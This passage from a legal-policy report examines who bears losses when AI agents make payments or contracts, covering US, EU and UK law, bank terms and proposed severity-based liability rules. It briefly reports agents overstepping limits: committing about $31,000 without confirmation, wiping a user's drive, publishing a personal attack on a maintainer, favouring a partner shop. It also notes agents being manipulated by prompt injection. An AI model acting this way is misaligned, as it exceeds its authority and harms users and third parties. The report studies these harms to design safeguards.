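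The rule is settled for a person who clicks a button, but it is unclear how it applies when an agent clicks. One view is that the consumer accepted the duty to pay by sending the agent. Another is that the rule exists to make sure a person sees the words on the button, which doesn't happen when an agent clicks. An AI provider can avoid most of the problem by showing the user the same information and a button such as "Buy for €40".

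Consumers in the EU can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they usually pay the return postage. Since June 2026, sellers have had to provide an online function for withdrawing. An order of printer paper is therefore nearly reversible for a household in France, while a US household depends on the shop's returns policy. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the agent still needs approval for those.

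### When a US bank has to refund a consumer

Contract law decides what the user owes the seller. A separate set of rules decides whether the bank must put the money back.

In the US, Regulation E limits a customer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers. It covers most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments but generally not wire transfers. After the loss or theft of a card or password, the limit is $50 if the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, and usually $500 if they take longer. If a customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

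A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Someone who wrote their PIN on the card keeps the same protection, and a bank can't remove that protection in its terms. Ignoring a warning therefore doesn't make the customer bear the loss from an unauthorised transfer.

The dispute over an agent's transfer is about whether it was unauthorised. If a customer gives someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to the official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if the person goes beyond what the customer allowed. For example, if you give your brother your debit card to buy milk and he buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund you.

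An AI agent that has the user's banking password would probably be in the brother's position. The regulation refers to a "person", which includes companies but not software. A bank could argue that the user bears the loss either way, because either the user made the transfer with a tool or the agent's provider made it with access the user gave. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that no regulator or court has decided the point.

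Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether a payment was authorised. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it. The same rule should presumably apply if the fraudster gets the password from the customer's agent. But US law normally treats a payment as authorised if a fraudster persuades the customer to send it, and it could treat a payment by a persuaded agent the same way. Agents in the *ScamWorld* tests guarded credentials much better than money, so they were more vulnerable to the kind of fraud for which US law gives consumers less protection.

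Credit cards fall under a different regulation, which caps a customer's loss from unauthorised use at $50 and lets customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. Neither protection is a good fit for Wagman's example of the badly booked family holiday.

### How banks and card companies responded in late 2026

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents active in customers' accounts. Several banks responded by changing their terms.

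| Bank | Position in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits and warns customers not to share login details with them; wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars outside companies from logging in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an AI agent in anyway accepts all losses |
| Citi | Doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions; the customer bears the loss even if the agent leaks the login details or someone hacks it |
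| Wells Fargo | May treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, including those that exceed the agent's instructions |

Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America's limits on AI agents will stay while the bank works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises. Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI agents.

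Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms, which took effect on 24 November. They extend an approach the bank already used for people. The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), treated everything a customer's representative did as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The new terms also make customers responsible for withdrawing an agent's access, keeping evidence that they did, and producing it if the bank asks. According to Colliander, the bank says this is because customers can withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't see the change.

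Regulation E requires only that the customer notify the bank, so the demand for evidence may go further than the law allows. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan accept that their terms apply only as far as the law permits. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits.

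The card companies offered customers little more help. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express was the only credit card provider that protected customers against an agent's incorrect purchases in November 2026. Customers of other providers had to dispute such purchases on the ordinary grounds. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the basic difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed payment mandate could provide evidence of what was authorised. On the same panel, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but no statute yet makes this a general rule.

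A provider should therefore never let its agent hold the user's bank password. A separate card with a low limit, or a payment service that requires approval for each payee and amount, caps the user's loss whether or not they win a dispute.

### Businesses and agreed security procedures

US businesses don't have Regulation E's protection. For bank transfers between businesses, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a second approver. A payment that passes the procedure counts as the customer's own, even if a thief sent it, provided that

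1. the procedure was a commercially reasonable way to prevent unauthorised payments, and
2. the bank acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written limits from the customer.

The customer can still avoid bearing the loss by proving that the thief neither worked in a trusted role for the customer nor got access through a source the customer controlled. A firm whose own agent sent the payment with valid credentials will rarely be able to prove this.

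In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves used a Choice Escrow employee's login to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered a system that required a second employee to approve each transfer, but Choice Escrow had turned it down twice because it was inconvenient. Choice Escrow bore the loss. A business that switches off its agent's second approver could also have to bear such a loss.

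*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) had the opposite outcome. Thieves took about $589,000 from a building company in Maine. The bank had originally asked extra security questions only for large transfers, but it had lowered the threshold to $1, so customers answered them for practically every payment. The appeals court found that this helped thieves by giving spyware on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers. The bank's software had also given the transfers unusually high risk scores, but nobody had acted on them. The court held that the bank's procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. The case establishes that asking about everything can count against a bank, although the court's reason was spyware rather than habituation.

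These principles are settled for payments ordered by people, including thieves. Whether a procedure is reasonable depends on the customer and on what similar banks offer, so the standard for AI agents will change as banks adopt better controls. A firm can improve its legal position now by giving its bank written limits, such as no agent payments above $2,000 to a new payee. If the bank ignores these limits when it makes a payment, it can't hold the firm to that payment.

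### Authorisation and gross negligence in the EU

In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If it was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a card or similar device was lost or stolen, and bears the full loss only if they acted fraudulently, intentionally or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and a record that someone used the right code isn't necessarily enough to do so.

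Gross negligence means much more than an ordinary slip. The directive's example is keeping a password next to the card in a form that anyone could read. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed AI agent is just as careless. National courts differ in how they apply the standard even to familiar frauds, and it is unclear how they will apply it to cases involving agents.

Current EU law protects customers much less once they have approved a payment. Suppose the user with the new roof lives in Germany and approves the transfer to the account on the forged invoice. The user chose the amount and the account, so the payment counts as authorised even though a fraudster supplied the account number.

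A new EU Payment Services Regulation will change this for some frauds. The Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on it in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster pretending to be their bank, as long as the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. This rule still wouldn't cover customers deceived by a fraudster pretending to be a builder. The agreement also makes banks liable if they fail to put proper fraud prevention in place, which could help more victims.

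### The UK's experiment with effective warnings

The UK has gone furthest in attaching liability to warnings. Its rules concern authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. British courts had offered these victims little help. *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) concerned a couple who had sent £700,000 to fraudsters in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to question a clear instruction from its customer.

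In May 2019, several large banks adopted a voluntary code under which they promised to refund blameless victims. A bank could refuse if the customer had ignored an "effective warning", which had to meet five minimum standards.

- Understandable: in plain language that means something to the customer.
- Clear: fair and not misleading.
- Impactful: likely to change the customer's decision, and plain about the consequences of a payment that nobody can recall.
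- Timely: shown at the point where it is most likely to affect the decision.
- Specific: tailored to the customer and to the type of fraud that the bank suspects.

These are sensible standards, and most would suit an agent's confirmation. But each bank judged its own warnings and saved money when it judged them effective. Victims under the code got back only about half of their losses in 2021. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld roughly three quarters of customers' complaints about this kind of fraud in 2020–21. Ombudsmen often found that the bank had shown a general message that didn't describe the fraud in question, or that the customer had good reason to carry on because the fraudster's story was convincing.

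Refunds also varied widely between banks. In 2022, TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, returned 91% of what its customers lost, while AIB returned 10%. Differences in customer behaviour can hardly explain a gap that large.

Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been mandatory for transfers within the UK.

| | Voluntary code, 2019 | Mandatory regime, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Those that signed | Nearly all that offer domestic bank transfers |
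| Effect of ignoring a warning | The bank could refuse a refund if the warning was effective | The bank can refuse only if ignoring a specific warning was grossly negligent |
| Who pays | Usually the victim's bank | The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank, half each |
| Limit | None | £85,000 per claim; the bank may deduct up to £100 |

The regime protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities. Its "standard of caution" requires customers to take account of a specific warning from their bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable requests for information and agree to a police report. To use this exception, the bank must prove that the customer failed to meet one of these duties through gross negligence. It can't use the exception against a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Under the regulator's guidance, it also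 can't rely on standard warnings that it attaches to most or all payments.

In the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in claims that the regime covered. They rejected about 2% of claims because the customer hadn't met the standard of caution. The code's figure is only roughly comparable, since the two schemes cover different claims, but customer carelessness has evidently become a minor reason for refusing refunds.

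Some banks had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Cases fell by 20% in 2024 and by another 8% in the first half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. Losses fell by 2% and then rose by 12% over the same periods. The regime covered only the last three months of 2024, and fraud changes for many other reasons, so these figures can't show its effect, but they make a large rise in carelessness look unlikely.

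Banks can now also delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives them an alternative to relying on the customer to heed another warning.

Suppose the user with the new roof lives in Britain. The user would probably get the money back, even after approving a screen that pointed out the new account, because the standard of caution concerns warnings from the bank or the police and this one came from the AI provider. If the agent had paid without asking, the outcome would be less certain, because the rules cover fraud that deceives a consumer and the fraudster would have deceived only the agent. The rules wouldn't help if the agent had sent the money to the wrong builder by mistake, since that isn't fraud.

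### Recovering the loss from the provider

A user who can't get the money back from the seller or the bank may turn to the company that provided the agent, but its terms of service will usually limit what the user can recover. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically offer such software to businesses "as is", exclude lost profits and limit their total liability to the fees paid. Under those terms, a firm that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200 for a year, even if its agent sent $18,000 to the wrong account. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Some countries also forbid suppliers to exclude certain liabilities or some consumer rights.

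Product liability can apply despite such terms, because it doesn't depend on a contract. The two relevant claims in US law are failure to warn, where a product lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger, and defective design, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

A good warning can defeat a claim of failure to warn, but not necessarily a claim of defective design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and it exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. But competitors were making tyres with a stronger bead, the inner edge that grips the wheel, which made such explosions less likely. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the design was defective. It followed the American Law Institute's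 restatement of the law, under which a manufacturer should adopt a safer design, where reasonable, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

The reason is that people forget warnings, overlook them or act in haste. An older approach, parts of which some states still follow, lets a seller assume that people will read and follow a warning. The studies of browser warnings and approval prompts make that assumption hard to defend for software. A provider that knows its users approve nearly every prompt will struggle to argue that one more prompt was a reasonable substitute for a spending limit.

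This doctrine has a serious gap for mistaken payments. US product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property, and courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. It is also unclear when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a design claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death. A user who loses $18,000 through a badly designed confirmation would more likely have to rely on consumer protection law or negligence. The tyre case is good evidence of how judges think about warnings, but users can't count on the same doctrine for a remedy.

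California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A customer whose agent publishes a false complaint about a builder can't use this defence, and neither can the agent's provider. Defendants aren't automatically liable, though. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of it was someone else's fault.

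California also sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different kind of harm. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring before several cyberattacks. A ruling could clarify what safeguards a court expects from a provider.

### The EU's product and AI rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The maker is liable for a defect even without negligence and can't exclude this liability by contract. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

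The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. If an agent wiped a drive of family photographs, as Google's Antigravity wiped one user's partition, a European owner could claim compensation, but someone in Heyneman's position could not.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to put safer design first. They must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and training. They must also build the system so that a person can understand and override its output and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so a prompt that people approve by reflex would be weak evidence of oversight.

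These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. They will apply to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An agent that buys paper or books flights is normally not high-risk, so most designers of payment confirmations will not have to comply with these duties, though they remain a useful checklist.

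### Settled and untested answers

"Settled" here means that a statute or a senior court has answered the question for ordinary cases. "Untested" means that no court is known to have applied the rule to an AI agent.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can software make a binding contract that nobody reviewed? | Yes, in the US | Settled |
| Does a deal bind the user if the agent broke its instructions? | It depends on whether courts treat the agent as a tool or as a representative | Untested |
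| Can a US user cancel their own agent's mistake under UETA? | Probably not, though some lawyers disagree | Untested |
| Can the rest of the page rescue an unclear order button in the EU? | No | Settled for people; untested when an agent clicks |
| Must a US bank refund a consumer whose agent had the password and overspent? | Probably not, until the customer has told the bank to stop | Settled for people; untested for agents |
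| Who bears the loss if someone hijacks the agent? | Unclear in the US, the EU and the UK | Untested |
| Does a US business bear the loss from a payment that passed a reasonable security procedure? | Usually | Settled; what counts as reasonable varies |
| Can a UK bank refuse a refund because the victim ignored a general warning? | No | Settled by the regulator's rules |
| Does a warning excuse a product that a safer design would have fixed? | Usually not, in the US or the EU | Settled for physical harm; purely financial losses mostly fall outside |
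| Can a defendant in California blame the AI's autonomy? | No | Settled by statute; courts have yet to work out its limits |

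## Tying liability to severity levels

Under current law, a provider can't be sure that building a careful confirmation for an $18,000 transfer will bring any legal benefit, and it may escape liability even if the confirmation is careless. A better rule would require the provider to do more for more serious actions before a user's approval moved the loss to the user. For a $40 order of printer paper, a clear instruction might be enough. For the $18,000 transfer, the provider would have to prove that the screen showed the decisive facts and that it had added a further safeguard, such as a limit or a delay.

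US negligence law already contains the reasoning behind this. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is negligent to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. By that test, a provider should include a confirmation for the $18,000 transfer, because the average loss it prevents far outweighs the burden, but can reasonably leave one out for the paper order.

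*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on fault in AI systems, points out that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses that Hand's test needs, which courts otherwise mostly have to guess. Providers might respond by not assessing risks at all, so a court should count a missing assessment against them.

Lia and Roy Dipta found that agents don't reliably become more careful as the stakes rise, so the provider has to supply the extra care.

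### Partial proposals

Several published proposals contain part of a severity scale for liability, but none appears to set out a full one, with a duty and a share of the loss for each level.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law, the law on people who act for others, as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They don't want courts to treat software as such a person, because companies could then blame the software for its mistakes, as Air Canada tried to do. They suggest that an agent explain how it has understood the task before it does anything irreversible. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by 9 a.m., and the agent spends $150 on a courier. An explanation beforehand would have shown that the agent took "urgent" to mean that the price didn't matter.

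Desai and Riedl also suggest "safe harbor" laws to protect companies that can prove through rigorous tests that they followed best practice. Courts have sometimes rewarded such efforts without a special law. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of eBay, which voluntarily spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and won when the jeweller Tiffany sued.

These suggestions separate reversible from irreversible actions but don't divide losses between user and provider. Desai and Riedl also treat mistaken purchases as less of a concern than this section does, because they expect existing payment checks to stop the most extreme ones. If an agent tried to buy a $24 million book, the card company would decline the payment. But an $18,000 transfer can pass all of these checks if the user has the money.

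In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that higher risk should bring higher liability. They would base each party's responsibility on its role and the level of risk, but they leave the actual shares to whoever applies the framework.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) ties liability to autonomy rather than severity. Over five levels, liability moves from the user to the developer as the agent works more independently. The scale is modeled on UK law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. The car can hand control back if it gives the person enough time or warning. Interface suggests that an agent's prompt could likewise return responsibility to a user who is able and required to intervene.

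Confirmations should give users a real chance to intervene, and a user who can't see that an account number has changed doesn't have one. An agent's level of autonomy is a poor substitute for the severity of its actions, though, because even a closely supervised agent can send $18,000 to the wrong account.

### Yao's Reasonable Agent standard

The most developed proposal is Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a four-part test of whether a developer took enough care.

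1. Confirmation: before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval.
2. Openness about uncertainty: when someone may rely on the agent's recommendation, the agent shows its sources and its doubts.
3. Checks during the work: on long tasks, the system regularly checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for instance by making permissions expire.
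4. Records: the company that controls the software keeps tamper-evident logs of instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

The logs matter most in court. Yao proposes that judges treat missing or selective logs as evidence of bad design. Judges could then infer that the missing records would have hurt the provider, or shift the burden of proof to the provider. Otherwise, a provider could protect itself by recording only what helps it.

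A user can give up some of this protection. If someone knowingly puts an agent into an automatic mode after a meaningful explanation, Yao would let that choice count against them. The waiver has to be informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Even a valid waiver has limits, so permission to "send replies autonomously" doesn't cover inventing damaging claims about someone. Many existing permissions wouldn't qualify as valid waivers. People who click "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, as most participants in one small study did, haven't really made an informed choice about an $18,000 payment.

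Yao's high-risk category has no levels within it, so a $3,000 payment and a $300,000 payment can trigger the same duty, even though the larger one puts a hundred times as much money at risk. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmations and calls for experiments on this. Evidence from approval prompts already suggests that they do, so a confirmation alone is weak proof of care at the highest severity level.

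### The standard applied to Davos

Yao would have a court put four questions to the log. Here they are for Heyneman's agent.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the user set a goal? | Yes, access to the Davos meeting |
| Did the harmful step serve that goal? | Apparently, since the agent agreed to the sponsorship while negotiating access |
| Did the user's permissions cover the step? | The log and settings would have to show this |
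| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it agreed to pay about $31,000 while the user slept |

The agent therefore pursued the right goal by means it chose itself. Yao compares it to an independent contractor, who is hired to achieve a result and decides how to achieve it. The client generally isn't liable for a contractor's wrongful methods. By analogy, the developer may have to bear the loss if the agent could agree to payments with no spending cap or confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he would bear part of the loss.

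One weakness of the analogy is that the contractor rule covers wrongs such as injuring a passer-by, not whether a contract binds the client. The organisers wanted a payment the agent had promised, so contract law would determine whether Heyneman owed it. Yao's argument is more useful if Heyneman then tries to recover the money from the provider. Even then, US courts often refuse tort claims for purely financial losses, so a legislature would probably have to adopt the standard before someone like him could rely on it.

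His claim would also be smaller than $31,000. He paid nearly €4,000, and he did get to attend.

### A schedule for the four levels

The schedule below sets liability rules for each level of the report's four-level severity scale. It is a proposal for legislators, or for providers willing to put it in their terms, and no country has adopted it. It divides a loss only between the user and the provider. The provider keeps the records, so it has to prove that it met its duty.

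| Level | Provider's duty | Proof | If the provider met the duty | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trivial | Keep a record and a working undo function | The log entry and evidence that undo worked | The user bears the loss | The provider pays to restore what the user lost |
| 2, minor | Act only on a clear instruction or a one-line approval | The user's own words beside the action | The user bears the loss | The provider refunds it |
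| 3, serious | Show the amount, the recipient, the full commitment and any known warning sign, then wait for approval | A copy of the screen, and a match between the approved details and the action | The user bears the loss | The provider bears it |
| 4, critical | Do the same on a separate device, and add a limit, a delay or a second approver | The same, plus evidence that the extra safeguard worked and that people catch errors on this screen | The user bears the loss | The provider bears it |

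At level 2, a provider may reasonably skip the confirmation it has a duty to request. Refunding the occasional unwanted $40 order can be less of a burden than asking about every order, so both sides may prefer refunds.

The proof should come from recorded screens and payment data. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's explanation may not match how the model reached its choice, and they doubt that explanations should determine liability.

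An approval also shouldn't protect a provider that hid a conflict of interest. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user wants a phonograph for under $450. The agent's provider has a deal with one shop, so the agent buys the phonograph there for $350, even though another shop sells the same model for $300. A user who approved the purchase without knowing this should get the $50 back.

The roof payment shows how the schedule works. In each version, the user loses $18,000 because a fraudster changed the account number on the builder's invoice.

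| Facts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves a screen that says "All details have been checked and everything looks good" | The provider bears $18,000 | The screen hid the new account |
| The user approves a red screen on a phone that points out the new account, then ignores a reminder while the bank holds the payment for a day | The user bears $18,000 | The provider met every part of its duty |
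| The user has signed a specific waiver that lets the agent pay this builder up to $20,000 without asking; the agent pays the new account at once | Each bears $9,000 | The waiver removed the question, but the provider still owed a delay |

The equal split for the waiver is only a convenient default, like the one between the two banks in the UK's refund rules, and a court could choose other shares. If a bank has to refund the user in any of these cases, only the remaining loss needs dividing.

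### Why providers would grade too high

The schedule gives providers a reason to use level 4 too often. Suppose showing the full level 4 warning always frees the provider from liability, and its customers face ten harmful transfers of $18,000 each.

A careful provider shows the red screen only for actions that seem to be level 4. Its software mistakes two of the ten accounts for the user's own, treats those transfers as reversible and lets them through without a warning. Another provider avoids such mistakes by showing the red screen for everything, including purchases of printer paper. The results below assume that users stop harmful transfers at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, which were 17% with few prompts and 5% with many.

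| | Careful grading | Red screen for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transfers with a warning | 8 | 10 |
| Share of those that users stop | 17% | 5% |
| Loss to users | $119,520 | $171,000 |
| Loss to the provider | $36,000 | $0 |
| Total loss | $155,520 | $171,000 |

Over-grading saves the provider $36,000 but raises the total loss by $15,480. Warning about everything would reduce the total loss only if the careful provider's software missed at least eight of the ten transfers, yet it saves the provider money if the software would miss even one.

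An outside body could set the severity levels, so that no provider could rate an order for paper as critical. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, describes a Senate bill, S. 5051, that would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify a user's consent and audit an agent's actions. NIST could add a severity scale. The firm lists liability among the questions the bill raises, giving the example of an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" that picks one far more expensive than the user expected. An outside scale would expose over-grading, but by itself it wouldn't change who pays in the table above, because all ten transfers belong at level 4.

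The law could stop approvals from protecting a provider whose customers see more than about one red screen a month on average. The provider that warned about everything would then pay the whole $171,000. Because the limit applies to the average, a provider could still show several red screens in a week to a household that needs them while buying a home.

Large enough penalties could also work. If the provider saved its $36,000 by showing 4,000 needless red screens, it would gain $9 a screen, so the penalty would have to exceed that. Grading an action's severity too low already costs the provider money, but only when users claim. If half of them never do, the provider should pay double on the claims that succeed. In serious cases, regulators may be able to act without a new law. Stern and Greenwood expect that state attorneys general might investigate agents' mistakes, depending on how often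 and how badly those mistakes hurt customers.

All three remedies require someone to judge whether a particular prompt was necessary. It might be simpler to reward results by having an approval shift only a share of the loss to the user, equal to the warning's success rate. If tests show that 17% of people catch such errors, the user bears 17% of the loss and the provider 83%. In the example, the careful provider would then pay about $135,200 and the provider that warned about everything would pay about $162,500, so over-grading would no longer save money.

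The rule also fits ordinary ideas of fault, since a user who misses an error is careless if nearly everyone catches it but not if nearly everyone misses it. It would help with causation too, because a court can rarely know whether a particular user would have noticed the new account on a better screen. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI agents, not an overhaul. He compares the causation problems they raise to those in medical malpractice, where the effect of treatment on a patient's recovery can be just as uncertain.

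Under this rule, if 60% of people catch such an error, the user who approved the good red screen for the roof payment would bear $10,800 and the provider would bear $7,200. The rule would cost the provider about $58 per transfer if 2% of such transfers are harmful, or about $3 if the user typed the payee and amount and the risk is one in a thousand. Users would pay for this through higher prices. A provider could cheat by making its screens so alarming that people refuse everything, so the tests would also have to count refusals of legitimate payments.

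### The person who approves becomes the scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while in Elish's version the person who is blamed protects the technology.

Some contracts deliberately shift liability to the customer. Zapvol's *Model Output Liability*, guidance from a small software vendor, includes a sample clause that makes customers responsible for all consequences of an action they confirmed. Larger companies get a similar result from disclaimers and liability caps in their terms. Reworked, a publication on workplace technology, describes these as typical of the major business AI providers.

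The schedule could make things worse if courts treated any level 4 screen as sufficient. An approval should therefore count only if the person had the decisive facts, enough time and a real option to refuse. For consumers, the law should also void clauses like Zapvol's. Moving the loss in proportion to the success rate also protects people, because the provider keeps most of the loss when most people would have made the same mistake.

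Even when the firm bears the loss, it may make a scapegoat of the clerk who clicked "approve". Records of how often other people miss the same error would show whether the clerk was unusually careless or the confirmation screen was badly designed.

### People who never approved anything

An approval can't take away the rights of someone who didn't give it. Yao describes a volunteer software maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution in early 2026. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator hadn't read the post, but the maintainer's injury would have been the same if the operator had read and approved it.

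Third parties should therefore be able to claim their full loss from the user or the provider, whichever is legally responsible. If both are, the victim could choose which one to claim from, and the user and provider could then divide the cost according to the schedule.

Contracts need more care because the other side may also be at fault. Riedl and Desai explain that nobody would trade with agents if users could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. A seller who reasonably relied on the agent should be able to enforce the deal, and the user can then claim against the provider. The seller's case is weaker if he had reason to doubt the agent's authority, for example because he knew he was negotiating with software in the middle of the night. In that situation, he should perhaps ask for a person's signature before relying on a $31,000 deal.

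### Consumers, firms and disputed levels

Consumers and firms need different versions of the schedule. A firm can negotiate its terms, employ a second approver and spread losses over many payments, so it should be free to accept more risk for a lower price. US law already allows this when a firm and its bank agree on a security procedure. Consumers can do little of this, so their protections should apply regardless of the terms of service.

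"Provider" can also mean several companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider and a company that customised the agent as possible defendants alongside the user. A consumer can't be expected to work out which company caused the mistake, so it would be fairer to let them claim from the company that offered the agent, which could then recover the money from its suppliers.

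After a loss, the parties may also disagree about which level applied. A provider might argue that BrightSpace's cleaning contract was only level 3 because its monthly price was low, but the level is based on the whole commitment, so the user would win that argument. The level should generally depend on the information the software had or could have checked before it acted, not on how bad the outcome was. For example, a public complaint about a builder stays at the same level even if it goes viral.

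Where the scale is unclear, the provider should meet the higher duty, but a regulator shouldn't penalise it for grading too high when either level was reasonable. The provider could send the user a copy of each level 3 and 4 confirmation as soon as they approve it, to prevent arguments about what the screen showed. Yao notes that the company most likely to face liability usually controls the main evidence, and the user's copy would reduce that advantage.

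### The Agentic Risk Standard

Courts take time, even with a clear schedule. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging compensation before the agent starts work. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, borrows from construction, online marketplaces and financial trading.

1. The user and the company running the agent sign an agreement that defines the task and what counts as success.
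2. An escrow account, which neither side can empty alone, holds the company's fee until an evaluator has checked the result.
3. If the agent needs the user's money to do the job, an underwriter can insure it. The underwriter sets a premium and may require the company to lock up a deposit.
4. If the job fails in a way that the policy covers, the company loses some or all of its deposit, and the underwriter pays the rest of the user's loss, up to a limit.

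The escrow is enough for a small job such as writing a report, because the user risks only the fee. The paper's example of a job that needs insurance is exchanging $10 for Canadian dollars, with a $2 fee, a 20-cent premium and a $1 deposit.

To simulate the system, Hua and colleagues calculate the premium as

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by the deposit × (1 + markup).

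For the $18,000 transfer with a 2% chance of failure, assuming a $1,800 deposit and a 20% markup, the premium is 0.02 × $16,200 × 1.2, or about $389. Few people would pay that to settle a builder's bill. If the true risk is one in a thousand, the premium falls to $19, but only if the underwriter can recognise a safe payment. Under the paper's formula, an underwriter that misses 10% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would estimate that risk at 1.1% and charge about $212. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that the researchers see accurate pricing as the real bottleneck.

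The standard spares the user from having to prove that anyone was careless. But insurance is optional. If the user declines to pay the premium or the company refuses to post a deposit, the job can still go ahead once the user signs a statement accepting the full risk. Signing that statement is itself a confirmation step, and it shifts the entire loss to the user. People who saw the statement often would presumably start signing it by reflex.

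The simulation suggests that users who have seen no failures would decline cover. Its users judge the risk from 100 past transactions. If one in a thousand transactions fails, about nine in ten users will see no failures and, apart from random error that the model adds, will conclude that they don't need cover. The statement should therefore have to meet the level 4 duty whenever the amount has to meet it.

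### Insurance

Ordinary insurance could pay victims without a new settlement system, but insurers have barely begun to price the risk from AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes most of this risk as "silent coverage", meaning that it is unpriced in firms' existing policies. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

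Insurers can reward better confirmations only if their premiums reflect the risk. Yao suggests lower premiums for systems that meet the Reasonable Agent standard and higher ones for those that let agents drift. Without this difference in price, insurance may encourage carelessness, because someone else pays for the mistakes.

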